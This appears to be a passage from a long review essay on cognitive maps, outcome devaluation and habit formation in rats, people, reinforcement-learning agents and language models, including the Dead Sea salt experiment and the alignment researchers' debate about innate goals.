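This is strong evidence about how models use a very small map, because changing the vectors changed the answers in the predicted way. But a map of three people and two links is much simpler than a maze, and the tests included no distances or blocked routes. Qin and colleagues also note that a model that reasons in writing may rebuild its map as it goes. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) gives an earlier example, in which models that had learned to write out a map before answering could handle larger grids than those in their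 training data. Examples in the prompt were not enough to make other models do this.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found something much closer to coordinates. They trained small GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids in which every square had an arbitrary name. One model learned to predict the next step of random walks. Others learned to give the shortest path between two squares after reading a walk through the grid.

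The researchers then erased the model's internal record of the directions in the walk, such as north or east, at different layers. When they did this in the early layers, the random-walk model could no longer complete loops of four to twelve steps. From the eighth of its twelve layers onwards, erasing the directions made no difference, so by then it had already computed its location. The shortest-path models depended on the directions throughout.

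The two findings are compatible. Two coordinates are enough to specify any place on a grid, whereas a family tree has no equally simple system. The random-walk model had also trained on a million grids of the same shape. Baumgartner and colleagues think exploration encourages a model to form a map, while training on routes encourages shortcuts that work only for similar problems. However, their models differed in their tasks as well as their training walks, so the experiment cannot completely separate the two effects.

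### A described maze and an experienced one

A written description gives a model information that an animal would have to gather by exploring. A rat that returns to a junction from a new side has to recognise it, but a text identifies the junction by the same name each time. The writer has also selected the facts that matter. Descriptions usually omit distances and angles, so CogEval could not show whether a model was using a map or a heading, as a shortcut test with animals sometimes can. One of its shortcut prompts states that a new room leads directly to room 6, where the $50 is. The model only has to understand that sentence, whereas Tolman's rats had to work out which path led towards the food.

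Revaluation tests also lose much of their purpose. A model-free learner fails them because it still relies on the values it stored in training. A language model that has just read about six rooms has no old habit of choosing room 2, and it can look back at every link while it answers. Passing shows that it can reason over the map in its input, but not whether it could have learned that map from experience. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge that people in the original experiments learned gradually, one state at a time, but think that putting the structure into words makes up for this. The description gives the model the information it needs, but it also removes the learning that the original experiments were designed to test.

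The models in Qin's experiments process text from left to right, so they had to encode information about the family before they reached the question that used it. This is a little like an exposure phase, but it lasted for only two short statements, which were still available to the model when it answered.

SPACE comes closer to experience, although the experimenters choose the route. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models explore for themselves. The usual environment had three connected rooms and 12 objects. The model could move, turn and look around for up to 20 steps. It then answered questions, such as where one object lay relative to another or what it would see from a given spot. For comparison, the same models answered questions using the log of a program that had explored the rooms systematically.

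| Model and environment | After its own exploration (%) | From a program's log (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3 | 60.5 |

Three people who explored for themselves averaged 86.7% with text and 96.4% with images. The difference between the two columns is probably due to where the models chose to look. GPT-5.2 often went through a new door before finishing the room it was in, and it stopped exploring too early. Even a simpler program's log of about nine steps raised GPT-5.2's text score to 83.9%. A test that supplies the layout would not reveal this weakness.

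Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned some objects after the first exploration and let the models look again. The models often kept to the objects' old positions even after seeing the new ones, especially when they worked from images. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) similarly has agents explore symbolic city maps before they answer questions about directions, distances and routes.

These designs make a model gather its own information, but that information stays in its input during the test. The models in *Theory of Space* also knew they were supposed to build a map, unlike a rat in an empty maze. To test what a model has learned rather than what it can read from its input, an experimenter has to remove that record, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their maze agents. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own exploration, which raised its success rate on the camera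 task from 2.5% to 47.8%. But they tested it in scenes it had never visited, so it had learned how to find its way in general rather than the layout of a particular place.

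## Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation tests whether a subject knows what its action produces and uses that knowledge, which is simpler than the knowledge of a layout that maze tests measure. The experimenter trains the subject to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and checks whether the subject stops. If it stops, the action was goal-directed, meaning that the subject chose it based on the expected outcome and that outcome's current value. If it continues, the action may be a habit, which a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

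The method gave psychologists a new way to approach the argument between Hull and Tolman. Tolman's theory, unlike Hull's, required a rat to expect the food it pressed a lever for. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, notes that theorists held versions of both views for most of the twentieth century but made little progress because they had no good way to test them.

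### Pairing the food with illness

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the test in four steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then inject lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
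3. The rats got the lever back, but it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.
4. The rats could then earn food again, which confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

The control group is necessary because recent illness might reduce pressing in many ways, such as by making a rat less active or less interested in food. The control rats had also been ill and come to dislike a food, and they differed only in that the lever had never produced that food. The other group's lower pressing therefore suggests that those rats knew what the lever produced.

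In the first of two experiments, the rats received the two foods on separate days. In the second, the foods alternated strictly within each session. The second design makes it harder to argue that the chamber reminded one group of a nauseating food and put those rats off doing anything there.

The illness must follow eating and not pressing, or it could punish the press. Nelson points out that a nauseating food delivered during a test can also punish the press, and so weaken even a habit. A drop in pressing during the last step is therefore not evidence that the rat expected the food.

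The last step matters most when rats keep pressing in the test without food. Adams obtained that result in 1980, after five days of training in which a press earned food only about once a minute in most sessions. The rats pressed as much as controls in the test without food, but less than controls when pressing produced food again. They had learned to dislike the food, but this did not affect their pressing until they encountered the food again.

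A model-free learner would have kept pressing the lever after the food lost its value. The rats in the 1981 experiments pressed less, so they knew more than such a learner does. But they did not need to plan, since a learner that uses successor representations would also pass the test.

### When rats keep pressing

In 1982, Adams tested whether longer training turns a goal-directed action into a habit. Rats earned either 100 or 500 food rewards, one for each lever press, and half of each group then acquired an aversion to the food. In a test without food, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards but had little effect on those that had earned 500. All the rats with the aversion pressed less once food returned, so the longer training had not stopped them from learning to dislike the food.

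The usual interpretation is that overtrained actions become habits. But the rats with 500 rewards had both pressed more and eaten more of the food, so Adams ran further experiments to separate the effects of pressing and eating. The table gives approximate numbers of presses, based on Nelson's account.

| Training | Presses | Food received | Pressed less after the aversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press rewarded, short | 100 | 100 earned | yes |
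| Every press rewarded, long | 500 | 500 earned | no |
| Some presses rewarded, over 2 days | 500 | 100 earned | yes |
| Some presses rewarded, over 10 days | 500 | 100 earned | no |
| Some presses rewarded, short | 550 | 100 earned | yes |
| Some presses rewarded, long | 4,550 | 500 earned | no |
| Some presses rewarded, short, plus free food | 550 | 100 earned, 450 free | no |

The number of presses does not determine whether rats respond to devaluation, because rats that had pressed 500 times over two days still did. The rats in the last row received most of their food with the lever withdrawn, and during training they pressed no more than a group that responded to devaluation. Yet they kept pressing for a food they disliked. Adams's evidence therefore supports the claim that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but not the claim that repeating the action causes this insensitivity.

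The reward schedule also affects whether rats respond to devaluation. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio schedules, which deliver food after a certain number of presses, with interval schedules, which deliver food for the first press after a certain time. Pressing faster gets a rat more food on a ratio schedule, but little more on an interval schedule. After the same number of rewards in training, rats on ratio schedules pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats on interval schedules did not.

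Other experimenters found no effect of overtraining. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same reward, one for much longer, and a third response for a different reward. The first two responses were equally sensitive to devaluation. In a 1988 study, Colwill and Rescorla found more sensitivity after longer training. Dickinson and others later suggested that having several responses and rewards helps a rat keep track of which response produces which reward. If so, an action becomes a habit most easily when only one response and one reward are available.

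A rat that keeps pressing a lever after devaluation may still know what the lever produces. In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again without further training, so they must have still known the outcome while the habit controlled their behaviour. At least some rats therefore fail a devaluation test because they don't act on what they know about the outcome, rather than because they lack that knowledge.

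### Five attempts to produce habits in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that, among 31 participants, those who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those trained for one day pressed less for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failures to find such an effect, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

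| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | avoiding a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | disconnecting one wrist |
| 1B | 72 | avoiding a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | removing one earphone |
| 2 | 43 | coins in a computer game | 32 or 160 trials per signal | announcing that some coins now lost points |
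| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | 1 or 3 days | eating one snack until it was no longer appealing |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 or 3 days | eating one snack until it was no longer appealing |

In the shock experiment, a signal on one side of the screen warned of a shock to that wrist, which people could prevent by pressing a pedal. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist, responses to its signal fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other. The extra training made no significant difference. In Experiment 3A, the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900, but both groups pressed less for the unwanted snack and not for the other.

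These failures vary in strength. For Experiments 2 and 3A, de Wit and colleagues calculated that the results were about four times as likely if extra training had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one. For 1A the ratio was only 1.8, and for 1B it slightly favoured an effect. But if repetition were building a habit, the most heavily trained group in 1B would be expected to be less sensitive than the least trained group, and it was not.

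The people may have formed habits that they could easily overrule. They knew exactly which outcome had lost its value, and de Wit and colleagues suspected that an explicit announcement encourages deliberate control. In Experiment 2, the researchers tried without success to make such control harder by giving people only a second to respond. They also note that people in the first three experiments could always choose between two responses, whereas the rats that formed habits had only one lever. This fits Colwill and Rescorla's results. But the snack experiments offered one active key at a time and used an interval schedule, and still produced no habits.

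Later work has partly revised this conclusion. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game on people's own phones in which longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more training and more rewards than the others, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and did not detect habits either. Overtraining can evidently make people insensitive to devaluation under some conditions, but the amount of training poorly predicts whether it will.

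### Repetition without reward

In the theories of Thorndike and Hull, rewards build habits. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits instead come from repeating recent actions, according to Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A simple version gives each action a strength H between 0 and 1. When the subject takes action a, its strength rises, and the strength of every other action b falls:

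H(a) ← H(a) + α·[1 − H(a)]

H(b) ← H(b) − α·H(b)

Unlike the model-free update, this rule has no reward term. If α is 0.1 and an action's strength starts at 0, ten repetitions in a row raise it to 0.65, whether or not they were rewarded.

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes a model in which a preference for each option builds up as a person considers their goals, and past choices give the habitual option a head start. The person may therefore choose that option even after its outcome has become worthless. The model reproduces results from two kinds of devaluation experiment and from experiments in which the correct response changes.

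Adams's results are a problem for the simplest version of this account. The rats that received free food failed the test, although they had pressed about as often as a group that passed. Spreading the same number of presses over ten days instead of two also changed the result. Food or spacing could affect how far the rat relies on its habits, but repetition would then be only part of the explanation. The human results are also a problem, because people who had pressed more than four times as often should have had a stronger tendency to continue.

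### Devaluation in simulated agents

Computer models can show which mechanisms would produce the effect of overtraining. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) describes an agent that plans only when the likely benefit justifies the delay. It changed its behaviour at once when the outcome lost its value after 40 training trials, but not after 240. By then its stored values for the two actions barely overlapped. Planning was unlikely to change the choice, so the agent kept using the stored values though they were out of date.

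In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) tested neural-network agents that learned to navigate a T-maze by camera. Each agent started at the bottom of the T, and there was an exit at the end of each arm. It moved according to four numbers that the researchers call its intention. A habitual system computed these numbers from what the agent was seeing and had recently seen. A goal-directed system searched for numbers that it predicted would lead to a goal, given as an image such as the view from the left exit.

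Each system produced an average value z and a standard deviation σ, which measures its uncertainty. The agent combined the two, giving more weight to the more certain system:

z = (z_habit/σ²_habit + z_goal/σ²_goal) / (1/σ²_habit + 1/σ²_goal).

If σ is 0.5 for the habit and 1 for the goal, the weights are 4 and 1, so the habit contributes 80% of the result.

The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. The researchers trained 50 agents for each of four lengths of time, then reduced the left reward to 0 and recorded where the agents went in the next two trials. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 training steps shifted clearly to the right exit. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps changed less, and their habitual systems had become much more certain. Some agents set off towards the left exit and then turned round.

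This resembles what Adams found with rats, but the agents had less to work out. At the moment of devaluation, the researchers replaced the goal image of the left exit with one of the right exit, so the agents did not have to work out that the left exit had become worthless and that the right one was now better. The simulation tested whether a new goal could override a trained habit, which is only part of what a devaluation test measures. The agents also continued to learn, so the second trial was not entirely free of new training.

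Longer training also slowed the agents' eventual recovery. As the longest-trained agents adapted to the change, their habitual systems became less certain and they relied more on their goal-directed systems, which also needed time to adjust. Han and colleagues think this may be because training had pushed the two systems to produce similar intentions. If so, an agent can be slow to change course without having a strong habit.

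### An experiment to tell weak goals from strong habits

Schulz and Scheuber approach devaluation through psychiatry, asking when an AI agent can provide evidence about a human disorder. One of their examples is compulsivity, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did. But after the experimenters said that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than the healthy people did.

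There are two main explanations for why the patients failed the devaluation test. Their goal-directed control may have been impaired, so that they had only a weak memory of which response earned which outcome, or their habits may have been too strong. Gillan's patients did know less about the outcomes, which fits impaired goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues also favour that explanation, because if extra training barely changes how people perform on devaluation tests, failing those tests is poor evidence of excess habit.

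Schulz and Scheuber propose training an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. One copy would be trained briefly and an identical copy for a long time. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by cutting its reward to zero during an extra phase without announcing the change, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test would give no feedback. The experimenter would also ask the agent which outcome each response earns, and would silence the network's direct pathway from cue to response. The table gives the two explanations' predictions for an agent that keeps responding.

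| Explanation | Brief against long training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed deficit | similar insensitivity after both | impaired | does not restore sensitivity |
| Excess habit | insensitivity only after long training | intact | restores sensitivity |

Schulz and Scheuber have published only the design, and there are no results yet.

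The check of outcome knowledge is a component check, which tests whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. An agent that does not know which response earns the devalued outcome has no reason to stop making it, so its failure to stop is not evidence of habit. The silencing step closely parallels Coutureau and Killcross's experiment, in which inactivating part of the cortex made rats sensitive to devaluation again. Those rats match the last cell of the excess-habit row.

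Schulz and Scheuber regard silencing as the most informative step for language models. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of habits, so the model might keep responding after long training because that text describes this pattern. Silencing changes the network but not the input, so the input cannot explain a change in the model's response.

Silencing is also the hardest step, because it requires an agent with distinct goal-directed and habitual components, which current networks rarely have. Han's agents have two systems, so they might be a good first subject. The separation is incomplete, though, because both systems act through the same network and learn to resemble each other.

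The design cannot show whether rewards or repetition built the habit. Schulz and Scheuber leave out the repetition account because it makes the same predictions as excess habit in this experiment. Adams's comparisons suggest that an experimenter could test it by training two copies of an agent to make the same number of responses but giving one far more rewards. If only repetition matters, both copies should be equally insensitive to devaluation.

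### Telling an agent or letting it find out

For a language model, the two ways of devaluing an outcome test different abilities. Suppose a model has learned in training to answer "left" to a circle, earning a blue coin, and "right" to a square, earning a red one. If the experimenter tells the model that answering "left" is now worthless, it can pass by following an instruction, without knowing anything about coins. If the experimenter instead says that blue coins are now worthless, the model must also remember which answer earns them.

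Even then, the new value is in the model's input when it chooses, so it does not have to revise anything it has stored. Developers also train language models extensively to act on such statements. A failure is hard to interpret as well, because the model may have ignored the message or treated it as unreliable. The test therefore mainly measures whether an instruction can override a trained response.

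To test revaluation, the experimenter would instead have to give the model blue coins that earn nothing. The coins must arrive without the circle and without the model answering "left". Otherwise training would weaken that answer directly, just as illness after pressing could punish a rat's press. When the circle returns, the model can pass only by combining what it learned about the answer with what it has since learned about the coin. The model must also be able to observe the coin separately from its reward, because if the outcome were only a score, there would be nothing apart from the reward to devalue.

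If a record of the worthless coins stayed in the model's context, it would work much like a written message. The experimenter would therefore have to store the change in the weights through further training and start the test in a new conversation.

People also respond differently to what they are told and what they experience. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, and others were only told that a shock would follow it. Both groups showed the same fear response when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only those who had received the shock responded.

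A language model might fail the version based on experience without having any habit. The models that Lampinen and colleagues trained could recall facts but often could not use them for a new purpose. A model might likewise know that "left" earns a blue coin and that blue coins are worth nothing, yet fail to combine the two facts. The experimenter would need to test whether the model knows each fact separately, and then give it both in its context to see whether it can combine them there. If it can, but still answers "left" in the main test, a comparison with the briefly trained copy could help show whether long training is the cause.

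## The Dead Sea salt experiment

In an ordinary devaluation test, a rat has a chance to learn that its food has lost value. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed that chance by depriving rats of sodium for the first time in their lives and observing their reactions to a cue for a salt solution that had always disgusted them. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call this the Dead Sea salt experiment because the solution was about as salty as the Dead Sea and three times as salty as ordinary seawater.

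### The first sight of the lever

The experimenters fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted solution straight into their mouths, since rats will not usually drink anything so salty. A metal lever came out of one wall with a sound before a squirt of salt solution. A second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound before a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever signalled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. This is Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does.

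After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. The next day the levers came out again without any solution, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good.

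The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared after the injections. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. All of them stayed within 8 cm of it from then on. Robinson and Berridge tested each of these changes separately. If the injections had made no difference, changes this large would have occurred by chance between 0.8% and 3.8% of the time.

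The other levers help rule out simpler explanations. If the drugs had just made the rats more active, or if sodium-deprived rats liked to gnaw metal, the rats should have gone to the third lever as well, but they almost never did. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change. Robinson and Berridge accept that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive, but this would not explain why the rats chose the salt lever over the third one.

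Later that day the rats received the salt solution again. They licked their lips and paws, a sign of pleasure, about 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Tasting the solution after the lever did not make the lever any more attractive. A few days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

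Krieckhaus and Wolf had reported a related effect in 1968 and explained it partly by latent learning. Their rats, when short of sodium, pressed more on a lever that the experimenters had paired with salt. In such experiments, however, the cue might only have shown the rats a way to relieve an unpleasant state. In the 2013 experiment, the rats gnawed a lever that was not salty and had never produced salt when pressed, which suggests that the lever itself had become attractive.

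### Recordings from the brain

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. One tone signalled the salt solution, another sugar and a third nothing. The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain region involved in reward. During training, only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly. Once the rats were short of sodium, but before they had tasted any salt in that state, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. Their response to the other two tones did not rise.

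A rat cannot approach or gnaw a tone, so the firing was not a by-product of approaching the cue. The recordings are less clear evidence that the cue's value changed from bad to good. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the signal may have gone from nothing to strong without ever having been negative.

In 2013 Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The largest increase was in part of the nucleus accumbens, another reward region, where Fos was 1,700% above normal in rats that were short of sodium and also saw the salt lever. Sodium shortage alone had much less effect. The orbitofrontal cortex, which helps predict the value of outcomes, also appeared more active, but the increase was not statistically significant. Wirsig and Grill found in 1982 that rats could still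 revalue salt cues after their neocortex was removed, so revaluation probably does not depend on the neocortex.

### Why past experience predicts avoidance

A model-free learner would have kept avoiding the salt lever, and so would a model-based one. As in case (d) of the small maze described earlier, the model-based learner could predict the outcome, but it would still value salt based on past experiences, which were all disgusting.

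To pass, the rats had to remember that the lever signaled salt, not just something bad. They also needed some way to work out how valuable salt was to a body short of sodium. They could not have learned how to do this, so the ability must have been innate.

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula for a cue's incentive salience, which is how strongly the cue attracts an animal and makes it want what the cue signals. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the underlying idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra suggested that cues take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict, and Toates added that this attraction depends on the animal's current bodily state.

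In the formula, r is the learned value of the reward that the cue signals, V(next) is the learned value of whatever comes afterwards, and γ discounts it. The factor κ (kappa) stands for bodily state. It is 1 if the animal is in the same state as in training, and more than 1 if the animal now needs the reward more. There are two versions:

multiplicative: salience = κ·r + γ·V(next)

additive: salience = r + log κ + γ·V(next)

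Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3, as in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, and nothing follows the salt. If sodium shortage raises κ to 5, the multiplicative version gives 5 × (−1.3) = −6.5, so the rat should avoid the lever even more. The additive version gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the rat should approach it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used the additive version for salt and kept the multiplicative one for rewards that become more or less attractive without changing sign. They considered allowing a negative multiplier, but this would reverse the order of similar rewards. If three salt solutions had values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the most attractive. Adding 4 to each would make all three attractive and preserve their order.

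The additive version describes the result but hardly explains it. With a learned value of −1.3, any κ above about 3.7 makes the lever attractive, and nothing in the formula determines κ beforehand. Dayan and Berridge raised a deeper problem, although Berridge had helped devise the formula. Using the multiplicative version, they pointed out that κ applies only to the immediate reward, which a model-free learner cannot separate from later ones. Such a learner also could not tell which cue a sodium shortage should affect. The formula therefore requires knowledge of outcomes that a model-free learner lacks.

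### Reward as the reduction of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning avoids the need for a separate κ by defining reward as the reduction of a need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt by giving an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In its simplest form,

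reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose the ideal sodium level is 100 and a squirt of solution adds 10. At a level of 100, the squirt raises the drive from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10. At a level of 70, it reduces the drive from 30 to 20, so the reward is +10. The same salt changes from bad to good without any new learning about salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also makes the usefulness of salt depend on the body's current state.

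This explains why the solution tastes good to a deprived rat, but not why the lever attracts the rat before it tastes the solution. An agent that had stored a value of −10 for the lever would still avoid it. The agent must instead store how much salt follows the lever and work out the reward from its current sodium level.

An agent does not have to plan to pass this test. Millidge and colleagues proposed a learner that stores a separate value for each type of reward, and it could pass if its weight for salt could change from negative to positive. Dayan and Berridge call the rats' behaviour model-based because it depends on the identity of the outcome, but they allow that the mechanism may be simple. In what Pavlov called stimulus substitution, a cue activates some of the same sensory areas as the thing it predicts. The lever might therefore have evoked saltiness, and the brain would then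 have responded to that saltiness as it should when the body is short of sodium.

### When rats must taste first

Other experiments suggest that rats do not know which rewards a new need makes valuable. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, describes one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty and tested them without giving them either reward. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have quenched their thirst.

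Another group had first received both rewards while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. In the test, these rats strongly preferred the lever. A third group had received the same rewards while hungry and showed no preference, so familiarity with the rewards was not enough. Psychologists call this incentive learning, in which an animal has to sample an outcome in a new bodily state before its actions reflect the outcome's new value.

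The same need for experience may explain some failures in the early maze studies. Thistlethwaite found in 1952 that rats trained while thirsty kept going to the water side when they became hungry, but switched after eating the food in the maze while hungry. Robinson and Berridge also mention experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state.

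In 1992, Balleine found both patterns in the same rats. To get food, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap in front of the food tray. After training, Balleine changed how hungry the rats were and then tested them without food. These rats had not sampled the food in their new state.

| Training | Test | Lever pressing | Opening the flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | frequent | rare |
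| Full | Hungry | slow | frequent |

The rats' lever pressing still matched how hungry they had been during training, while their use of the flap matched how hungry they were at the time of the test. So an experimenter's conclusion about whether a rat "knows" what food is worth in a new state depends on which action they measure.

### Cues, actions and delays

Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain may evaluate cues and actions differently. A cue for salt could draw directly on an innate response to saltiness, whereas a decision to press a lever would rely on remembered experience of the outcome. They also consider an explanation based on earlier work by Daw and colleagues, in which both kinds of behaviour use the same knowledge. In this account, the rat can estimate the outcome's new value, but it is less certain of the estimate in a new bodily state, so it follows its old habit until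 it tastes the outcome again. This uncertainty might affect its response to a cue less, because the rat does not also have to judge whether an action will work.

The evidence on dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal reward, is mixed. Dayan and Berridge note that incentive learning continues when drugs block dopamine receptors, but that these drugs make reward cues less attractive. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue triggered less dopamine after rats had eaten their fill, even though the rats had not experienced the cue with the food again since it became unwanted. But those rats had probably been full many times before, so they could have learned that fullness makes food less valuable. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens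 did not reduce rats' appetite for salt, which is evidence against a central role for dopamine. However, that experiment measured the appetite for salt itself, which may not depend on the same signals as attraction to a cue.

Byrnes thinks that timing matters more than the difference between cues and actions. In his theory, the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, which it learns from experience and can extend far into the future. The other is specific to the body, such as a prediction that salt is about to arrive. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which regulate basic needs, compare these bodily predictions with the body's current state. Byrnes proposes that the bodily predictions fade within seconds or when something else has to happen first.

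The salt lever extended for eight seconds, and the rats received the solution as it retracted. In the Dickinson and Balleine experiment, rats had to press a lever, walk to the tray and open its flap. Balleine's result fits this account, because the rats opened the flap just before eating. The flap might also have smelled of food and acted as a cue, but a more careful experiment in 1995 again found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the food.

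An experimenter could test the two explanations by leaving a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the solution. If Byrnes is right, the rats should still learn to avoid the lever but no longer rush to it when they first need salt. The experimenter would first have to confirm that the rats had learned to avoid the lever, since a gap also makes any Pavlovian association harder to learn.

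### The debate among alignment researchers

Byrnes studies how the brain's methods of motivation might apply to future AI, and he introduced the salt experiment to AI alignment researchers in 2020. Rats learn most of what they know from experience, but genes gave the rats in the experiment the goal of eating salt when short of it, even though nothing in their lives had rewarded that. Byrnes hoped that programmers could use a similar mechanism to influence the goals of an AI system that learns as the brain does. He pictured them writing a general learning algorithm and a separate "steering" part that evaluates the algorithm's plans, as the brainstem and hypothalamus do in the brain.

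Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected to the idea that evolution had installed a simple goal. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, a concept rats don't have. Rats ended up with complicated machinery that makes salt attractive in the conditions their ancestors met. Yudkowsky argued that this looks simple to people only because their own brains contain similar machinery. On this view, the experiment is a warning about how far a system's goals can differ from what its training selected for.

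Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers to the genes, which build the steering part directly, not to natural selection. This answers the objection for the kind of system he had in mind, but he expected that system's learning algorithm to look quite unlike a deep neural network trained by gradient descent. Developers train language models that way, so his reply offers little reassurance about them.

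Another participant suggested that the brain has a built-in category for food and scores each food by how well it supplies what the body currently lacks. Byrnes largely agreed, but thought this left out the hardest step, which is connecting a learned concept to an innate response. The brain learns its concepts from experience, so genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of neurons will represent a particular food, let alone a metal lever.

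In 2020 Byrnes wrote that the brainstem judges any plan that comes to mind, such as eating a carrot from the fridge, against the body's current needs. The 2024 essay limits this claim considerably, because rats in the incentive learning experiments apparently expected sugar water but did not act as if it would relieve their thirst. The innate circuits therefore cannot judge every plan an animal considers. An artificial agent built with this mechanism would have the same limit for goals more than a few steps away.

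### What a machine version needs

A machine version of the experiment requires an agent with a need that is always met during training. For example, the agent could have gauges for food, water and sodium. During training the food and water gauges rise and fall, but the sodium gauge stays full, and the agent always loses points for salt. It therefore learns a low value for a cue that signals salt. The experimenter then lowers the sodium gauge for the first time, which makes salt valuable.

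The agent must be able to sense this change without having experienced its effect on reward. If the experimenter gave it salt in the new state, this would become a test of incentive learning. The experimenter should score the agent's first choice when it sees the salt cue again, before any salt arrives. Including a cue that signals nothing would show whether a low gauge makes the agent approach everything.

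There is no reason to expect an ordinary network to pass, because the sodium gauge never moved in training. The network could not have learned how to respond when the gauge fell, and its behaviour might change arbitrarily. The designer could build in a rule that salt is good when sodium is low, as evolution did for rats. The experiment would then test whether the agent can connect that rule to a cue it has learned about. Alternatively, the agent might work out from food and water that a low gauge makes the matching substance valuable. That would be more impressive than what the rats did, since they presumably did not have to infer what a sodium shortage meant.

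### A proposed test of reward signals in language models

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) proposes a related test for language models, but nobody has reported running it yet. The test builds on an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who used rewards to train a small model to move through a maze of emoji tiles. One emoji earned a positive reward, another a large penalty, and the rest a small penalty per step. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that differed between good and bad outcomes. They called it a functional welfare axis and interpreted it as the model's estimate of how well it was doing.

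Pushing the model's activity along this axis, a technique called steering, made its answers more positive and confident, and pushing the other way made them less so. But this does not show that the model uses the axis as a reward signal. In ordinary training, the reward changes the model's parameters from outside, so the model does not need an internal signal to learn from it.

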